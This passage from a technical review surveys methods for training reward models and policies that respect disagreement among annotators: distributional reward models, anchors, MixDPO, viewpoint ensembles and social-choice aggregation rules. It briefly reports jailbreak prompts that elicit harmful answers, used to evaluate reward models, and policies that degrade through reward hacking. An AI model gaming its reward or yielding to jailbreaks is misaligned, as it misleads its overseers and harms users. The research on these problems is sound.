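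They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and the denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each response's distribution. A value of 1 would mean no hidden context. For X, Y and Z, the value would be about 0.18.

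In the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The method had detected the conflict without any record of which objective each label was based on. In the categorical form, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The harmlessness labels alone scored 0.53 in this form, the same as the mixture in the mean-and-variance form, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one form but not as an absolute measure of disagreement. The categorical models also had a small training bonus for spreading out their probabilities, which may have lowered their values.

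The researchers then took 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher and, on ordinary prompts, how often it scored higher the response annotators had found more helpful.

| Reward model trained on the mixture | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
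|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when responses were scored by a low quantile. When scored by their means, both forms favoured the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Using the low quantile reduced the number of failures from 47 pairs with the standard model to 25 with the categorical one, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. In one example, a user asks for a Wikipedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal, but it was helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, so its scores were more spread out and its low quantile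 was below the refusal's.

This is good evidence that the method can find a hidden conflict, but the conflict was between two labelling objectives, not between social groups. The researchers also made the conflict large and evenly balanced, whereas a social minority may be small and its members may disagree with each other. The test also favoured caution, because refusing was the right answer to every jailbreak prompt. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a policy on the new scores.

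### What comparisons cannot show

The predicted spread also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example with two responses to prove that comparisons are not always enough to rank responses by average benefit. Everybody scores the first response at 0. In one population, half the people score the second at +3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In another, half score it at +1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split their votes evenly, so no method, including a distributional one, can use the votes to tell the populations apart.

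The same problem affects the choice between X and Y. If everybody scored Y at 1.5 instead of 0.5, no votes would change, but Y would have a higher mean than X. A low quantile has a different weakness, which is that its choice depends on which response is divisive, and the vote doesn't show this. The 70/30 vote for X over Y would also arise if everybody scored X at 0 while 30% scored Y at +2 and 70% scored it at −2. Y would then be the divisive response, and a 10% quantile would pick X. Many datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so the reward model has to infer which response is divisive from similar prompts.

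Inattention could also explain a split vote. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log odds of a choice as the difference in reward multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default pull towards one of the responses. A 70/30 vote has log odds of about 0.85, which could come from a reward gap of 0.85 with full attention, a gap of 1.7 with half attention, or no gap and a default pull of 0.85. The paper proves that comparisons alone cannot separate these explanations, and concludes that neither more of the same data nor a larger reward model would help to do so.

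### Fixing the scale with anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses another ambiguity in the mean-and-variance form. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted votes unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change affects which response has the highest quantile. But the scale does affect how strongly a given beta restrains the policy, and a standard deviation of 2 means little until the scale is fixed.

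The paper's solution is to add judgements of single responses against two fixed standards, or *anchors*, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let the thresholds be τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of scores above each threshold. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people think a response passes the lower one and 50% think it passes the higher one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If about 98% instead thought it passed the lower threshold, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 0.5.

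These equations work only if the scores follow a normal distribution. They fail when a population splits into two distant camps, which is when a minority most needs the method to work. With thresholds at −1 and +1, for example, 70% of people would say that X passes both and 30% that it passes neither. The two z values would be equal, and the formula would divide by zero.

Existing datasets rarely include human judgements of this kind, so the researchers generated substitutes by scoring each response with a reward model or a DeepSeek language model. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. Each response therefore received one automated judge's verdict, not the share of people who thought it passed, so the estimated spread may reflect that judge's standards more than disagreement between people. The researchers also discarded every pair with an exactly even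 vote, which removed the most divided cases.

Anchors improved the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. With Llama-3.2-3B trained on MultiPref, a standard model scored 71.7%, the mean-and-variance form without anchors scored 73.2%, and the versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the existing reward model that supplied one set of anchors scored 93.1% there, so much of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. The comparison didn't include a model with the same extra information but no variance output. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the standard model scored 59.3% and one of the anchored models scored 58.2%.

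The researchers also trained small policies on the scores. Those trained with anchored reward models kept improving or held steady, while those trained with the unanchored mean-and-variance form soon got worse through reward hacking. When the researchers used an anchored model to pick the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to better choices. They measured quality in both experiments with a larger, single-score reward model, so the results support caution as a defence against hacking but do not show whether any minority was better served.

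Response times might be another way to measure how strongly people feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence until they decide, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. Without the response times, this model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The approach does not need to know who made each choice, which helps because many large datasets are anonymous or contain few comparisons per person. However, reading speed and the length of the responses also affect how long people take.

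### A range of preference strengths

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another. In ordinary DPO, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses y₁ is a logistic function of βΔ. Δ measures how much training has raised the log probability of y₁, relative to the reference policy, compared with that of y₂. MixDPO treats β as a random quantity and averages over its distribution:

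$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\operatorname{logistic}(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

Training fits the distribution of β along with the policy. Imai and colleagues tried lognormal and gamma distributions, both of which allow only positive values.

Because β is always positive, everyone in the model ranks the two responses in the same order. If Δ is positive, every possible β gives y₁ more than half of the vote. The model can only treat the 30% in a 70/30 vote as people who weakly prefer the majority's response but happened to choose the other one. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method represents differences in how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

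Averaging over strengths does not prevent preference collapse either. A fixed β of 0.1 turns a 70/30 vote into odds of about 4,800 to 1 for the majority's response, as before. If β were equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, its average would still be 0.1, but the best fit would favour that response by about 7,100 to 1. The logistic curve flattens as Δ grows, so a mixture of strengths needs a larger Δ to produce the same vote share.

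The subgroup results use the *preference margin*, the log probability of the response an annotator chose minus that of the one they rejected. Under ordinary DPO, education groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins, which was not visible in an average over all comparisons. On PRISM, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, neither version of MixDPO lowered the margin of any age, gender, education or employment group, and the average across groups rose. This is encouraging, but margins can rise because a policy has become more extreme. Doubling every pair's margin would double a positive average without changing which response the policy favours in any pair.

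In the main results for Pythia on PRISM, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the DPO model's responses to the supervised model's 51.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the lognormal version of MixDPO and 62.3% for the gamma version. The paper's fuller set of results gives 58.7%, 61.0% and 64.0% for the same settings, so the size of the gain over DPO is uncertain. In that second set, a lognormal distribution kept fixed during training reached 63.5%, which suggests that learning the distribution was not essential. On Anthropic's dataset, the gamma version did worse than DPO in the main results, at 58.2% compared with 69.3%.

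Imai and colleagues also propose using the learned variance of β to measure how much preferences differ within a dataset. The variance generally converged to lower values on Anthropic's data, which came from about 115 annotators, than on PRISM or Community Alignment, which drew on far larger and more varied groups of people. But since β cannot be negative, the model can represent opposite preferences only as weak ones, so the variance cannot distinguish people who want opposite things from people who barely care.

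## Ensembles whose members stand for different viewpoints

A viewpoint ensemble has a separate reward model for each pattern of preferences, so it can record who wants what. A distribution of scores loses this information. In the earlier 70/30 example with responses X and Z, one member would have the majority's scores and a weight of 70%, and another would have the minority's scores and a weight of 30%. The ensemble then shows that the people who dislike X are the ones who want Z.

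Preference comparisons aren't labelled with the viewpoint behind them, so the viewpoints that the ensemble's members represent must be inferred during training. How well this works depends mainly on whether the data record which choices came from the same person.

### When the data show who chose

*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) is a standard statistical method for sorting data into unlabelled groups. It starts with a rough guess at each member, then alternates between assigning each annotator to the member that best predicts their choices and retraining each member on the choices of its assigned annotators.

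Suppose four annotators each choose between a blunt response and a tactful one for four prompts. Ana and Ben choose the blunt response every time, Cal chooses it three times, and Dee never does. For simplicity, each ensemble member predicts a single probability of a blunt choice for all prompts, starting at 60% for member 1 and 40% for member 2.

Cal's choices have a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4, or 0.086, under member 1 and 0.4³ × 0.6, or 0.038, under member 2, so Cal is assigned to member 1. Ana and Ben are also assigned to member 1, and Dee to member 2. Of the 12 choices by member 1's annotators, 11 were blunt, so retraining raises its prediction to 92%. Member 2 has only Dee's choices, none of which were blunt, so its prediction falls to zero. Nobody changes member in the next round, so the procedure stops. A single model fitted to the pooled choices would have predicted 69% for everyone,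 which doesn't match the actual rate of any of the four annotators.

A softer version splits each annotator's weight between the members. Cal's choices are 2.25 times as probable under member 1 as under member 2, so member 1 gets 69% of Cal's weight and member 2 gets 31%.

| Annotator | Blunt choices | Share given to member 1, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 4 of 4 | 84% | 98% |
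| Cal | 3 of 4 | 69% | 81% |
| Dee | 0 of 4 | 16% | under 1% |

Retraining with these shares as weights moves the members' predictions to 87% and 38% after one round, and to 93% and 15% after two. The soft version takes longer to separate the members, but it commits less to a poor first guess. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training a policy to serve the worst-off group, as using the hard version.

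Both versions need several choices from each annotator. If each person had made only one choice, the data would contain only the pooled 69%. Two members that both predict 69% would fit this perfectly, but so would a pair in which one always predicts blunt and the other always predicts tactful, weighted 69% and 31%. The members must also start different, because two identical members would fit every annotator equally well and stay identical after retraining.

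Developers also have to choose the number of members. With two members and three viewpoints, at least one member has to blend two viewpoints, and the smallest group's viewpoint is the most likely to be lost. Adding members doesn't guarantee that each one represents a real viewpoint, because annotators who click at random are best modeled by a member that predicts an even split on everything.

### Matching vote shares without names

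In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) set a goal that requires only the share of votes for each option, not a record of who chose what. They also doubt that people should be sorted into fixed groups, because preferences change with context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Let p*(y₁, y₂) be the share of annotators who prefer y₁ to y₂ for a given prompt. An ensemble has reward models r₁ to r_k with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. Its own share for y₁ is the total weight of the members that give y₁ the higher score:

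$$\hat p(y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\big]$$

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two shares is no more than ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The average is over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the model before preference training. An ε of 0.01 means a typical error of ten percentage points. Only the order of a member's scores matters, not the gap between them.

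Halpern and colleagues intend developers to train a separate policy on each member. A system could then show the user every policy's answer, pick the policy that suits the user, or sample a policy according to its weight. The definition assumes that each policy almost always gives the response its member scores highest, which is nearly true when beta is small. A small beta causes preference collapse with one reward model, but can preserve the split in preferences with several. Suppose two members, weighted 70% and 30%, score two responses 0.85 apart in opposite directions. At a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, each policy gives the response its member scores higher more than 99.9% of the time, so sampling by weight produces the two responses about 70% and 30% of the time.

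### How many members, and how hard they are to find

An ensemble with one member for every annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be enormous, and nobody knows the annotators' full preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that, for a single prompt with m possible responses, a smaller ensemble of m(m−1)/2 + 1 members can match every vote share exactly. For ten responses, that is 46 members.

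No algorithm can always find a calibrated ensemble in polynomial time when one exists, unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of problems computer scientists believe to be intractable is easy. This holds even for one prompt and exact vote shares. The proof uses the fact that some sets of vote shares are impossible. For example, if everybody prefers A to B and B to C, nobody with a consistent ranking can prefer C to A. An algorithm that always found a calibrated ensemble when one existed could also be used to detect when none did, and that would solve a known hard problem about ordering the points of a network.

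The result concerns perfect calibration in the worst case, so it does not rule out good approximations. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of order 1/ε members is always enough for an error of ε. If we pick k annotators at random and give each one a member with equal weight, the share who prefer y₁ has an expected squared error of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one such ensemble must do as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) members, rounded up, are sufficient for a population of any size. For an ε of 0.01, 25 members are enough. Eight members guarantee an error of about 0.031, the square root of which is about 18 percentage points.

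This guarantee protects the average more than it protects small groups. If an otherwise perfect ensemble left out a 5% minority, no vote share would change by more than five points, so the squared error would be at most 0.0025. An ensemble could therefore meet a target of 0.01 with no member representing the minority. Twenty-five annotators picked at random would include nobody from that minority 28% of the time.

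### Fitting each member to what the others miss

The proof assumes access to annotators' true preferences, so it does not provide a way to train the members. For that, Halpern and colleagues use forward stagewise additive modelling, which adds one member at a time. They train the first reward model on the vote shares instead of the majority's verdicts. For each later member, they calculate the *residual*, which is the true share minus the ensemble's current share, and train the new member to predict it:

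$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p - \hat p - \sigma(r_{\text{new}}(y_1)-r_{\text{new}}(y_2))\big)^2\Big]$$

σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error and moves on to the next member.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B and the first member also prefers A, so the ensemble's share for A is 100%. If A is listed first in the pair, the residual is −0.3. A probability cannot be negative, so training pushes the new member towards preferring B as strongly as possible. If B is listed first, the residual is +0.3, which the new member fits exactly by giving B a 30% chance, so it still favours A. The method as written therefore depends on the order of the responses in the data. If both orders are equally common, the best fit gives A a 20% chance, so the new member prefers B. Weighting the first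 member 0.7 and the new one 0.3 then matches the annotators' vote. On a unanimous pair, the best fit is 50%, so the new member is not pushed towards either response.

Those two members can produce vote shares of only 0%, 30%, 70% or 100%. A 55/45 split would need different weights or another member, which is one reason larger ensembles can fit better.

### The experiments and their baseline

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They compared them with the best possible *deterministic* reward model, one that always sides with the majority. On prompts held out from training, two to four members were enough to beat it, and the gains tapered off at around six.

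That baseline is easy to beat because it treats every vote as unanimous. On a pair where a share p of annotators prefer the majority's response, its squared error is (1 − p)². A rule that ignores the responses and always predicts an even split has a squared error of (p − 0.5)². The baseline's error minus this rule's error is 0.75 − p, so the even-split rule has the lower average error across a dataset whenever the average majority is below 75%.

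| Dataset | Pairs | Who voted | Average majority | Baseline's error minus that of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | About 4 people per pair | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people on average | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.6 people on average | 84% | −0.09 |

If the held-out prompts resemble the rest of the data, a method could beat the baseline on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 without learning anything about people's preferences. The result on Reddit summaries is more informative, because always predicting 50% would do worse than the baseline there. PersonalLLM is by far the largest dataset, but its votes come from other reward models, so it does not measure disagreement between people.

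A single Bradley-Terry model is a stronger baseline than the deterministic model if its scores are read as probabilities. On a 70/30 pair it can predict 70%, with no error, while the deterministic model's error is 0.09. But in the earlier example of a population split 51/49 between two rankings of three responses, the Bradley-Terry model overestimated support for the compromise, whereas an ensemble of two members with those rankings and weights would match the vote split on every pair. An ensemble could therefore be better calibrated than an ordinary reward model, but the experiment doesn't show this, because the only single model it compares with the ensemble is the deterministic one.

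Even an accurate probability from one reward model would not provide separate policies for separate viewpoints, so it also matters whether the ensemble's members rank responses differently. To test this, Halpern and colleagues drew 100 varied responses to each of 50 prompts and ranked them with every member. Each member's top-ranked response stood in for a policy trained on that member. The rankings differed, though least on the Reddit data. This is weak evidence of distinct viewpoints, because reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on the same data also often chose different responses.

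The chosen responses are more revealing. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five members shown chose cautious, neutral answers that differed in length and emphasis. For a question about the most difficult sport, two of the five chose the same response. Halpern and colleagues note with approval that the members do not drift into contradictory extremes. But people do contradict one another about religion, and the members of an ensemble that represented them would presumably do so too. The lack of contradiction may be partly due to the 100 candidate responses, which all came from one language model and may not have included a committed answer on either side. Training a policy on each member would be a better test, since a policy can learn to give responses that the original model rarely gives.

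### Removing outliers can remove a minority

A calibrated ensemble may include a member with views that most people would strongly reject. Halpern and colleagues want to be able to drop such members, so they define a *disagreement score*, the probability that a member and a random annotator prefer different responses in a random pair. A member is an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest score any reward function could achieve, plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. (This β is a cutoff and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) They prove that outliers make up at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that the ensemble without them has a calibration error of at most

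$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta-1}\right)^2$$

The theorem implies, in effect, that dropping unpopular members does little harm to average calibration, but not that the dropped members were harmful. Suppose a perfectly calibrated ensemble has one member for 90% of the population and another for the 10% who disagree with them on every pair. The majority's member disagrees with a random annotator 10% of the time, and the minority's member 90% of the time. With a β of 6, the cutoff is 60%, so the minority's member is an outlier. Removing it leaves an ensemble that always predicts the majority's preference, but the calibration error rises only to 0.01.

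Smaller groups are at greater risk because the ratio between the two scores grows as the group shrinks. A minority is safer if people also disagree about many unrelated things. Suppose the two groups differed on only a tenth of pairs, and everybody was split 70/30 on the rest for other reasons. An ensemble member that took the minority's side on that tenth and the popular side elsewhere would score 36%, against 28% for the majority's member, which is far from the cutoff.

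The removal procedure in the proof can remove members that don't meet the definition of an outlier. It ranks the members by how far they are from the ensemble's overall vote shares, then removes the furthest ones, up to 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight, or a fifth when β is 6. In an 80/20 population divided on every pair, the procedure removes the minority's member, even though its disagreement score of 80% is only four times the lowest and so doesn't make it an outlier. The training method itself doesn't include this procedure, so developers could leave it out.

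Shen and colleagues suggest judging members by the responses they score highly. They would test each member on existing safety datasets, switch off any that gives unusually high scores to responses marked as unsafe, and have people inspect what the remaining members reward most. This method also depends on somebody's judgement of what is unsafe, but it would not remove a member just for being unpopular.

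### The same votes from different people

Even perfect calibration does not determine which viewpoints exist. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair of responses, so matching those splits cannot show which rankings people hold.

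| | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | Half B, A, C and half C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Favourites | A and C | B and C |
| Everybody's second choice | B | A |

The two populations have identical vote shares, but B is nobody's favourite in the left one and A is nobody's favourite in the right one. An ensemble with the left-hand rankings would therefore be perfectly calibrated for the right-hand population. Yet policies trained on its members would give A, which nobody there likes best, half the time, and would hardly ever give B, the favourite of half the people. Collecting more votes would not help, since the shares are already exact.

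Two choices from each person are enough to tell these populations apart, as long as we know which choices came from the same person. On the left, everybody who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while on the right, they all prefer C to B. Asking people to pick the best of all three responses would also work, and Halpern and colleagues recommend rankings or best-of-several judgements for this reason. They accept that the true viewpoints cannot be determined from vote shares and aim only to find an ensemble that matches the votes.

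Vote shares also do not show whether the same people are in the minority on different prompts. A calibrated ensemble could therefore predict votes correctly with members that do not represent any actual person's views, such as one that dissents on both abortion and gun control when no person does.

### Newer methods and what they need to know

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) applies expectation-maximisation to individual comparisons instead of annotators, and trains several policies directly with DPO. It divides each comparison among the policies in proportion to each policy's weight times the probability it gave to the recorded choice. This doesn't require annotator identities, but a single choice is weak evidence of the viewpoint behind it. If two equally weighted policies predict a blunt choice at 60% and 40%, 60% of that choice goes to the first, whereas Ana's four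 choices together assign 84% of her to it. Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO uses a small network to set them from the prompt.

*MiCRo* also starts without identities. Shen and colleagues train several scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model, with weights that depend on the prompt. This stage can separate patterns in the data but does not show which one a particular user wants. They therefore use 50 examples per attribute to retrain the network that sets the weights. The prompts in these examples state the user's aim, such as clarity or humour. Heads that predict a choice poorly lose weight exponentially.

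Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a model that predicts a new person's next choice from some of their earlier ones, without retraining or a set of viewpoints fixed in advance. They also give the model the time each choice took, which indicates how strongly the person felt.

| Method | What the data must record | What differed in the test | Result on held-out data |
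|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-DPO (three heads) | Only the choices | Three automated scores for film reviews | Sentiment 0.654 (DPO 0.610), grammar 0.241 (0.216), informativeness 0.326 (0.363) |
| MoE-DPO | Only the choices, if the prompt shows which preference applies | Film reviews and book reviews | Sentiment 0.639 for films (DPO 0.603) and 0.734 for books (0.648) |
| MiCRo | The user's stated aim, for a small sample | Nine attributes in the RPR dataset | 82.2% accuracy (single reward model 65.9%) |
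| In-context adaptation | A new person's choices and response times | Choices between foods | 70.5% accuracy after 16 examples (63.1% without times) |

Bohne and colleagues report that their three heads specialised, but the evidence is slight. Each head's average share on the type of comparison it was supposed to learn ended between 0.31 and 0.35, close to the 0.33 of an equal division. Using three separate copies of GPT-2 instead of three heads raised the grammar score to 0.465, though informativeness, at 0.350, was still below ordinary DPO. That version had about three times as many parameters, which may account for some of the gain.

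MiCRo has the clearest results, but its advantage depends heavily on the comparison. A version with fixed weights reached 78.4% on RPR, so adapting the weights added about four points. When the training data came from a much larger collection, a single reward model scored 80.0% on RPR and MiCRo 81.1%. In the original test, MiCRo was worse than the single model on creativity (62.9% against 68.1%) and storytelling (75.3% against 83.8%). Labels from the target user seem to help more than a stated aim. When Shen and colleagues set the weights of the same heads with 16 labelled test examples per attribute, accuracy rose to 89.7%.

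Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single linear attention layer cannot adapt in context to every person's preferences from choices alone, but they argue more broadly that such adaptation is impossible. This model averages a person's choices and then applies a fixed linear map. The average levels off as preferences get stronger, and no linear map can undo that for every person. Under the paper's own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's preferences from enough varied choices, so the failure comes from the architecture. In simulations with GPT-2, a more capable model, adding response times to choices raised accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of person from 69.4% to 87.5%. However, the proof for response times averages over many people who share the same preferences, which assumes that somebody already knows which people are alike.

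None of these tests involved groups of people who wanted different answers from a language model. The film-review scores and the RPR attributes represent different standards of quality, much like the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The food study involved 42 real people, but choosing a snack doesn't require judging a text.

### Do reward models follow a stated preference?

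Another way to serve different viewpoints is to keep one reward model and state the user's preference in the prompt. MiCRo's router also relies on stated preferences. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well 24 reward models and scoring methods respond to such preferences. Each of the 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles and a set of prompts, each written to fit a different response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

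| Reward model | Correct in a pair | Best of four found | Same ranking for three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 asked to rank the responses (235 billion) | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | – |

Even the best reward model failed to pick the right response from four options about half the time. A model almost thirty times larger did no better, and rewording the request without changing its meaning usually changed the ranking of the responses. Zhou and Li found lower accuracy on writing and reasoning tasks than on chat.

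The preferences in RMGAP concern style, such as formality and length, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Preferences about values may be easier or harder to follow. But the test states the user's preference, which a reward model trained on pooled votes would have to infer. If current reward models often fail even when the preference is stated, adding a description of the user to the prompt is not yet a reliable substitute for training separate ensemble members.

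## Combining several reward models into one policy

A perfect viewpoint ensemble can still produce a policy that serves only the majority. Suppose one member scores every response exactly as 80% of the population does, and another exactly as the remaining 20% do. If the developer trains the policy on an average of their scores weighted in those proportions, the majority's scores count four times as much and will usually determine which responses the policy favors. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with desirable properties does not necessarily produce a policy that shares them.

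*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the poor treatment of minorities to the averaging of preferences, and recommends preserving people's differences while training the reward models. Its experiments change only that stage, so they do not show what the policy should maximise afterwards.

### Four rules and one example

Suppose the two groups score three responses. Response A suits the majority, B suits the minority, and C is a compromise that both find fairly good.

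| Response | Score from the 80% group | Score from the 20% group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A developer could train one policy on the weighted average of the scores or on the max-min objective, which raises the score of whichever group is worse off. They could also train a policy for each group, then either pick one at random with probability proportional to group size or give each user the policy for their group. The next table leaves out the KL penalty, so every policy maximises its objective.

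| Rule | Responses given | 80% group gets | 20% group gets | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A always | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Max-min | C always | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sampling among policies | A 80%, B 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| A policy for each user | A to the majority, B to the minority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted average favours A whenever the larger group makes up more than 60% of the population. Sampling never produces the compromise, C, because C is neither group's favourite. Sampling also leaves the minority with a third of what C would give them.

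Choosing a policy for each user works best if the system knows which group the user belongs to. If it guesses correctly with probability q, each group gets an average of q, so both would do better with C when q is below 0.6. A system that falls back on the majority's policy when unsure would make most of its mistakes with minority users.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares training one policy to an election with a single winner. A mixture of policies, or a policy that adapts to the user, is closer to an election with several winners or a personalised system.

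Averaging and sampling can give very different results even when they combine the same group policies. Let π_u be the ideal policy for group u, trained with the usual KL penalty, and let w_u be the group's share of the population. Then

$$\pi_{\text{average}}(y) \propto \prod_u \pi_u(y)^{w_u}, \qquad \pi_{\text{sampling}}(y) = \sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y)$$

The first formula follows from the ideal policy's exponential form, because multiplying exponentials adds the scores inside them. Suppose there are only two responses and each group's policy gives that group's favourite 99% of the time. With 80/20 weights, sampling from the two policies gives the majority's favourite 79% of the time, while training on the weighted average of the rewards gives it 94% of the time. If each policy gave its group's favourite 99.99% of the time, the figures would be 80% and 99.6%.

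Weighted averages are easy to adjust. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, explain that rules such as max-min normally require retraining whenever their settings change. Their method replaces the harder problem with a series of weighted averages. They also propose training a small portfolio of policies that covers a wide range of rules, so that decision-makers can compare them before choosing one.

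### The groups' scores have no common scale

Max-min depends on comparing one group's scores with another's. Suppose we halve the minority's scores, so that B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.3. If the policy outputs C with probability q and B otherwise, the majority's expected score is 0.6q and the minority's is 0.3q + 0.5(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.625, so the max-min policy now outputs C 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. On the original scale, the minority's expected score has risen from 0.6 to 0.75 and the majority's has fallen to 0.375, though nobody's ranking of the responses has changed.

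If someone prefers B to C, their scores could be 1 and 0.6 or 0.5 and 0.3, and the comparison does not show which set is right. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap from how consistently a group chooses one response over the other. But a group's votes may be inconsistent because its members care little or because they disagree with one another, so consistency is a poor guide to how much a response matters to them.

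The zero point is a separate problem, because adding 1 to all of a group's scores leaves every predicted vote unchanged. If we add 1 to the minority's original scores, the majority's score for each response is never higher than the minority's, so max-min picks A. If we instead add 1 to the majority's original scores, max-min picks B. The same votes can therefore lead max-min to pick any of the three responses.

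Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) generalize this result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They consider rules that combine the groups' scores for a response into one number. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum can rank responses the same way for every set of scores that fits the votes. Adding a constant to one group's scores raises every response's weighted sum by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The result rules out max-min and the *Nash product*, which multiplies the groups' scores together. *TriAlign* (2026) uses the Nash product to stop training from favouring the majority or groups that the model already serves well.

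The theorem does not cover rules that also use a group's scores for other responses. One such rule minimises the worst *regret*, the largest gap between the score any group gets and the best score it could have had. Adding a constant to a group's scores changes both equally, so it cancels out. Shirali and colleagues cite a version of DPO by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that aims to minimise a form of worst-case regret.

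| Rule | Original scores | Minority's scores halved | 1 added to minority's scores | 1 added to majority's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A | A | A | A |
| Max-min | C | 62.5% C, 37.5% B | A | B |
| Nash product | C | C | 58% A, 42% C | 58% B, 42% C |
| Smallest worst regret | C | 71% C, 29% A | C | C |
| Sampling among policies | 80% A, 20% B | 80% A, 20% B | 80% A, 20% B | 80% A, 20% B |

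Halving the minority's scores helps them under max-min but hurts them under the regret rule, because it makes their losses look smaller. The weighted average also depends on scale, since tripling the minority's scores would put C ahead of A, by 0.84 to 0.80. Sampling and choosing a policy for each user have the advantage of never comparing one group's scores with another's.

A developer could fix the scale by convention, for example by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy. This makes the calculation possible, but it also requires the developer to choose which groups' gains count as equal, and that cannot be determined from the votes alone.

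### MaxMin-RLHF: the argument and the algorithm

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced the max-min objective to preference training for language models. They took it from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory that society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members.

They begin by arguing that one reward model cannot serve a divided population. Suppose 90% of the majority prefer a response, but only 10% of the minority do. In an 80/20 population, the pooled vote is 74%. That is 16 points from the majority's own vote and 64 points from the minority's. Their theorem extends this reasoning to the trained policy:

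$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

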